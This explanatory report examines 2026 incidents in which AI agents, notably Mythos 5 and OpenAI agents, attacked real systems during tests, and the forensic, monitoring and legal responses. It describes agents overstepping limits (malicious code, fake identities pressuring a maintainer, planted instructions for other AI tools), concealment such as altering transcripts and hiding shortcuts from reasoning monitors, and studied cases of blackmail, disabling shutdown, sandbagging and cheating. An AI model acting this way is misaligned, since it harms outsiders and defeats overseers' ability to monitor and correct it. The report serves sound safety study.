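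A search that finds no incidents still gives some information about how common they are. Under what statisticians call the "rule of three", if *n* independent runs contain no incident, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. This is because, if each run has a chance *p* of an incident, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when *n* × *p* reaches 3. If Anthropic had found nothing in its 141,006 runs, it could have excluded rates above about one in 47,000.

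Smaller searches rule out much less. A company that checked 1,000 runs and found nothing could rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000. If incidents were as common as in Anthropic's first search, 1,000 runs would contain none about 96 per cent of the time. The company would need to check about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

The rule also holds only if the search catches every incident in the records. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. Anthropic's larger scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about, but a method that missed nearly half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twelve. A better check would be to plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

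### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task.) Anthropic had told the models to attack something and said they were offline, but had left them connected to the internet. It also contrasted Claude, which had used a route that was already open, with OpenAI's agents, which had exploited an unknown security flaw to get out.

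Anthropic cautioned that there was no sharp line between the two kinds of failure, and that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in how far it went to publish its package, whatever it believed. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

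Several outside commentators also focused on the testing arrangements. The security experts in Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title. BTW Media argued that the common defect was that no independent system decided whether a destination and an action were authorised. After the fourth incident, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the test supply chain, because one partner had built all the environments.

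The fourth incident is the best evidence for this view. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish and tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

But the July judgement relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and Anthropic soon moved away from it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. By 9 September it was calling these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also said it should not have made "such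 strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements.

The change came partly from experiments in which researchers replayed the transcripts, sometimes after editing them. One result undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. The original outcome may have been lucky, but the model might also have stopped more often if given more actions. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

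The September account also changed Anthropic's description of the damage. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 4.7 taking data from the real company. It now added that the model had deleted a user's account. On the other hand, it believed that all 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. A day later, Anthropic corrected two more details, including how many systems the research model had managed to enter. An investigation that takes a week will contain errors like these, so a company's first account is best treated as provisional.

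The two explanations are compatible. Sealing the environments would have prevented all four incidents, so the operational explanation identified the simplest remedy. But it does little to explain why the models responded differently to similar evidence that their targets were real. A purely operational explanation fits the British test especially poorly, because nobody had left the internet on by mistake there and Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions in about a fifth of the runs.

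Under Anthropic's new rules, outside testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated and that the exercise can be solved, then monitor the evaluation as it runs. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat a real website as a fake one, while the first still applies.

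Anthropic's checks of its recent tests found other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Anthropic does not say how many of these near misses there were. A record of how often they happened and what stopped them from becoming worse could be more useful to other companies than a report of a fifth incident.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, and employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement would initially last eight weeks, with an option to extend. These terms were much better than those OpenAI had offered in August.

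On 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. This is only weak evidence that no report existed, because the list also omitted METR's investigation of OpenAI, which had been public since August.

METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn, and the terms of that work give some idea of what to expect. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same kind of access as its employees.

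Better access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence. A report on the incidents might likewise be well informed but hard for anyone else to check.

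For now, the public depends mostly on Anthropic's account. The main exception is the Mythos 5 run, for which Anthropic released the transcript so that other researchers could analyse it.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR had already tried to collect cases from several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used those models. As part of this work, METR catalogued 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against the user's intention.

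Very few of these cases came from the companies' private records. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the companies supplied two, anonymously. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared, and METR found 24 by having an AI agent search public documents.

METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the agents in the catalogue were working on something else, such as a programming task. It scored each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

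Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. Two months after METR published the catalogue, OpenAI's agents went further and altered their transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face.

METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each tier, based on how hard it would have been for a human to do what the agent did and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. A model may judge its own behaviour generously, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do in the OpenAI investigation. Having another company's model rank the incidents too would be an easy check.

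Like the news databases, the catalogue is a poor guide to which company's agents behave worst. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic accounts for most of them largely because it publishes more. METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or catch.

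The terms of the exercise made disclosure easy to avoid. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of private information, and it could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Even with these protections, four companies together contributed only two incidents. They may have had few to share, but they may also have missed some because they had not looked for them. Anthropic did not know in May about the intrusions that it found in July.

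### When a post-mortem becomes research

A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. An early example from a large AI company is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, even when this meant encouraging anger or impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

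OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the influence of another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and the users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model, later called this the wrong decision, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when those concerns were hard to measure.

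The explanation was plausible and useful to other developers, who also train models on users' ratings. But OpenAI offered it as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment showing how much the ratings had contributed, such as a comparison with a version trained without them.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model. The first practised on deliberately impossible tasks and earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. The second did not get this training, and Anthropic also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now says that removing the training was a mistake and probably made the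 model more misaligned.

To test this, Anthropic resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the retrained version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. METR had proposed this kind of experiment, but the investigation of OpenAI could not include one. The result does not fully explain the July incidents, for which Anthropic found no single root cause. The scores also come from a small set of simulated scenarios that another model graded.

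Google's post-mortem of October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, is useful mainly for its measurements. During a training run, the company had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who judged the model by its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

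Google cited the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One accident in one run cannot establish how large the effect would be in another model, but it gives other companies something specific to look for. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and, in April, froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It did not publish a before-and-after measurement like Google's.

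Since 2025, the best company post-mortems have begun to include measurements, replays and sometimes a retrained model. Anthropic says it will regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, under set criteria. Companies still decide whether to write a post-mortem.

Google's result also matters for any company that searches its records, because the searches often rely on what models write. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the July incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the model's talk of a simulation was persuasive. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. A company therefore has to search the actions both with and without the reasoning. Incidents like the research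 model's will be harder to find if a model has learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

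## Experiments that test why a model misbehaved

When Anthropic revised its account of the July incidents, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what its models wrote about their own beliefs. Several motives can produce the same bad action, and the right remedy depends on which one was responsible. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make a slow program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If the model wanted to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protections.

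The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo apparently made a mistake. The OpenAI agent that continued its attack after describing it as outside the intended scope was misaligned.

Many cases are harder to classify because it is unclear what it means for a model to "know" something. A model may correctly call an action harmful when someone asks, yet never consider whether it is harmful while working on a task. Drawing on the researcher Jack Lindsey, the essay suggests that one part of a model could drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. The essay therefore uses "motivation" loosely to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

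### How an investigation works

The essay calls this kind of work model forensics. The same team's paper, *Model Incrimination*, sets out the basic procedure. Investigators read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations and work out what each one predicts. They then change the prompt or the setting, run the model many times with and without the change, and compare how often it misbehaves.

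If the model deleted the monitoring code to make the program faster, it should leave the code alone when the monitor no longer slows anything down. The monitor's speed should make little difference if the model deleted the code to escape oversight.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A dozen runs of each version would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 86 per cent from one of 18 per cent. Investigators would need about 320 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 13 to 6.5 per cent. That many runs would take little compute for a five-minute task but a lot for an agent that works for a day.

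Changing only one thing in a prompt is hard. The essay lists three common errors. An edit may accidentally alter something else that affects the behaviour, or leave traces of what it was meant to remove. Investigators may also wrongly dismiss two factors that are each enough to cause the behaviour, because removing either one alone has no effect. With very long transcripts, investigators can restart the model from different points to find the step after which the bad action became likely, and concentrate their experiments there.

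Investigators can't check their explanations against a model's true motive, so *Model Incrimination* relies on several independent experiments pointing to the same conclusion. According to the essay, a specific prediction that comes true is substantial evidence, but one that fails usually deserves little weight because the experiment may have been badly designed. This advice is reasonable for a young field, but it also makes it easy for investigators to keep a favourite explanation after the evidence has gone against it.

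### The model that skipped the repairs

In one of the paper's cases, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to install an automatic check for a common type of coding error, add a marker file, and save the changes to the project. The project already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or violate the prompt by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs.

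Kimi's chain of thought suggested laziness, since it often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. But it also included claims that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's, which would fit an honest misjudgement about what the job required.

The researchers tested whether Kimi took the shortcut because it was lazy or because it honestly thought the errors should stay. If it was lazy, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it thought the errors should stay, it should advise leaving them at least some of the time when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

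The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should choose the narrow option more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the repairs. They saw no such pattern, and concluded that Kimi was lazy but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

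They warn that this second conclusion could easily be wrong. Kimi may have suspected a test, been confused by the choice, or known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover anything up. The last possibility is the most serious, because the definition of misalignment requires knowledge but not concealment. OpenAI's agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their task and hardly ever reasoned about deceiving people, so many of them might also have passed a test for cover-ups.

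The evidence for laziness is much stronger than the evidence against misalignment, because a prediction based on laziness came true, while the researchers only looked for evidence of misalignment and did not find it. Looking for such evidence is also harder when misbehaviour is rare, since 100 runs of this task would produce only about 13 shortcuts to compare with the honest repairs.

### Worrying results with milder explanations

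The essay collects ten cases in which closer study of alarming behaviour suggested a less alarming cause. In the best known case, models that faced deletion in tests by Hopman and colleagues blackmailed people, apparently to save themselves. The prompt had told the models to analyse their situation and what it implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 86 to 18 per cent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed people.

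The original figure therefore depended heavily on the prompt, and self-preservation may not have been the main cause. But the instruction to think about its goals did not tell the model to blackmail anyone, and 18 per cent is still nearly one run in five.

In another case, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority. This explanation is more complete than the one for blackmail because the change to the prompt removed the behaviour altogether and also provided a fix.

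Some models had misread the test. When testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, the model made up results of its own. It had mistaken the material for a prompt injection (hidden instructions that an attacker places in something a model reads), which it had been trained to ignore. DeepSeek R1 seemed to do badly on a maths test on purpose. It had often interpreted a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

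Other explanations on the list are less convincing. Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt that another model would use to solve maths problems, and it often wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the cheating to poor judgement, because a reminder was enough to correct it. However, a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

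Misbehaviour with a milder explanation can still be a serious fault. The essay counts Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions among the benign cases, because the model was too eager to complete the user's task. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the same tendency recklessness and classed it as misalignment. It listed Mythos Preview's behaviour, such as searching a computer for users' credentials, as an earlier and less severe example of what went wrong in July.

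The researchers chose these ten cases to show that benign explanations are common, so the list cannot be used to estimate what share of alarming results have one. The cases do justify the researchers' basic rule of investigating before inferring a motive from an action.

### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions, which took place in ten of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

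In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools and sent messages and files to real people.

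The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

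The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. The misconfigured prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August the institute could not say how far the model believed this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely.

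### Replaying the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it thought they were fictional, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). UK AISI presented the results publicly on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

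When an agent run grows too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real.

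Each model ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of added evidence, for a total of 225 runs. In some runs, the model could continue its task for up to 50 turns. In others, it was stopped and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise. Another AI model made up realistic responses to everything the model tried, so nothing reached the internet.

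With about four added statements, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared the next step. By the rule of three, the true rate of continuing was probably above 88 per cent.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly find concerning. But the attack rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent, a much larger drop than all the factual evidence had produced. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An explicit ban in the user's instructions, where such bans normally appear, might have worked even better.

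These results undermine the simplest version of the "mistake" explanation, since correcting the supposed mistake made no difference. They do not prove that Mythos 5 had the harm in mind as it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs in the replay contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may not have considered the question until the researchers asked it. The essay's definitions do not settle whether a model "knew" something that it did not consider at the time but would have said if asked.

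Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third description, "motivated reasoning", which means much the same as Anthropic's "biased reasoning". They asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its answers. In 90 per cent of answers, it took the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

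Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers also stress that every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person, so arguments that the maintainer was real were much less likely to be wrong. A fairer test would include cases where the model could finish its task only by concluding that someone was real.

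Anthropic found better evidence of bias in a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It showed fresh copies of the model individual results from that run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to interpret a result as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The model's ability and the evidence were the same in both cases, but the difference could still come partly from the context the copies didn't see, which included a false statement that the model had no internet access.

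Similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognised as real, gave a different result. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions about which targets were in scope would probably have helped. With Mythos 5, a developer would do better to rely on barriers that work whatever the model believes, and to change the training.

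### Anthropic's verdict on the same attack

Anthropic published its own assessment of the institute's incident on the same day as the replay. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported that the model had overreached severely. Anthropic had judged its own four incidents less harshly, saying that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. In the institute's incident, the model had created fake people and rewritten its own public messages.

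The two reports support each other but are not fully independent, because the institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked. The institute is also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

Nothing this serious had shown up before Mythos 5's release. In the system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in alignment tests roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic has since said that its tests had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

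### Whether other models do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replay on seven models. All except Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

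The replay also gave every model a summary of an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun. To see whether models would start one themselves, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and ran eight models on them two to five times each.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
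|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. It frequently continued the attack in the replay. Models may be more willing to continue an attack that looks like their own earlier work than to start one. If so, one bad decision early in a long task could matter a great deal. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

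The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also better at recognising a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer models raised it far more often. In the replay, models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better test detection.

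In Anthropic's own simulations, which were modelled on the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time. In the institute's exercises, the rates were 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Rates that differ by a factor of 30 to 100 are a poor basis for predicting what either model would do in real use.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found in pre-release tests that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But in 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved better with a real maintainer.

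Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 similarly described its surroundings as simulated when they were real, and an evaluator who excused every attack that a model called simulated would have excused the attacks in July. OpenAI has found models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the internal work it examined.

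### Causes outside the model, and the records to find them

A model's motives are only part of the explanation for its misbehavior. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods that aviation and other industries use to trace human error to its causes. It divides the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors, such as training data and the software around the model, are the same wherever the agent is used. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are the last step before the incident, and system and contextual factors help produce them.

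In the institute's incident, the likely system factor was training that too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, although Järviniemi and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this. The open internet connection and the misconfigured prompts were contextual factors. The model's cognitive error was treating a common type of file as proof that a person was fictional. Anthropic can change the training, and the institute can restrict internet access and check its prompts without waiting to learn why the model reasoned as it did.

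Ezell and colleagues intend the framework to generate hypotheses. They say that to test these, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Public databases rarely contain it, partly because logs can include private information.

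*If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that to rerun an incident, a developer needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. These may not be enough if the agent used a live website, because the site will have changed, and no ethical investigator would attack the same maintainer again. The institute had another model imitate the internet, which made the experiments possible but also gave the tested models cues that the environment was simulated.

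### Explaining away a true case

Investigators rely on a model's chain of thought for their first ideas about what to test, so a model that omits its real reasons there can mislead them before the experiments begin. The essay points out that a monitor able to answer any yes-or-no question about a model perfectly would not solve this, because investigators would still have to think of the right question. Direct questioning can also mislead them, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

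Experiments on behaviour offer partial protection because they can contradict what a model writes. When researchers changed the evidence, Mythos 5 carried on attacking, which contradicted the explanation that it thought it was in a simulation. That was a typical milder explanation, and it had seemed convincing in July.

A more capable misaligned model would be harder to catch, since it could choose to misbehave only when it had a plausible excuse. Investigators have good reasons to expect an innocent explanation, because many earlier scares had one, and exaggerated stories about AI have made people more sceptical. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer an innocent explanation. With enough attempts, someone can usually find a prompt change that makes a bad behaviour disappear. This shows that the behaviour depends on the prompt, as nearly all behaviour does, but not whether the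 model knew it was doing wrong.

The essay proposes testing the methods on cases where the answer is known. Researchers would prepare two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and see whether an investigator can tell them apart. The team tried a rough version in which an agent has to repay a friend. One copy of the agent has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. For the other copy, the researchers change the friend's address everywhere it appears, so the agent sends the money to the wrong person while trying to do its job. If investigators often concluded that the first copy had made a mistake, companies would have reason to doubt the same conclusion in a real incident.

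## Duties to report, and the choice between confidentiality and publicity

Nearly everything known about the attacks of July 2026 comes from records that companies and the UK AI Security Institute chose to release, and the law required them to release little of it. California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, but none of the three clearly covers the attack.

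### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
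2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

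Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of even a very dangerous model but had not yet used them, the clause on weights would not require the developer to report the theft.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) have the same four categories. The laws differ mainly in timing. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The other two states give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

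New York and Illinois will also require large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to send quarterly summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California has a confidential channel for such summaries. Officials could learn of near misses this way, but only if the developer had assessed them as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

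### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act has a broader list of harms. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition covers harm that has happened and leaves out near misses. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

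A separate article of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. It keeps the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. Reports should also include a root-cause analysis and data on near misses connected to the incident. Near misses unconnected to a serious incident do not need to be reported.

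| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Whether near misses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only under the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only under the deception clause |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Only under the deception clause |
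| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident |

The code's category for cybersecurity breaches is the closest match to the attack on Hugging Face. But the EU's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

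### Whether the Hugging Face attack counted

In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been physically hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could have applied.

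In July, Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and found every part of it uncertain. Public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigation has since found that agents altered the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. That strengthens the case for deception, but the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a grader is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. OpenAI also says no tampering affected the logs its monitors used.

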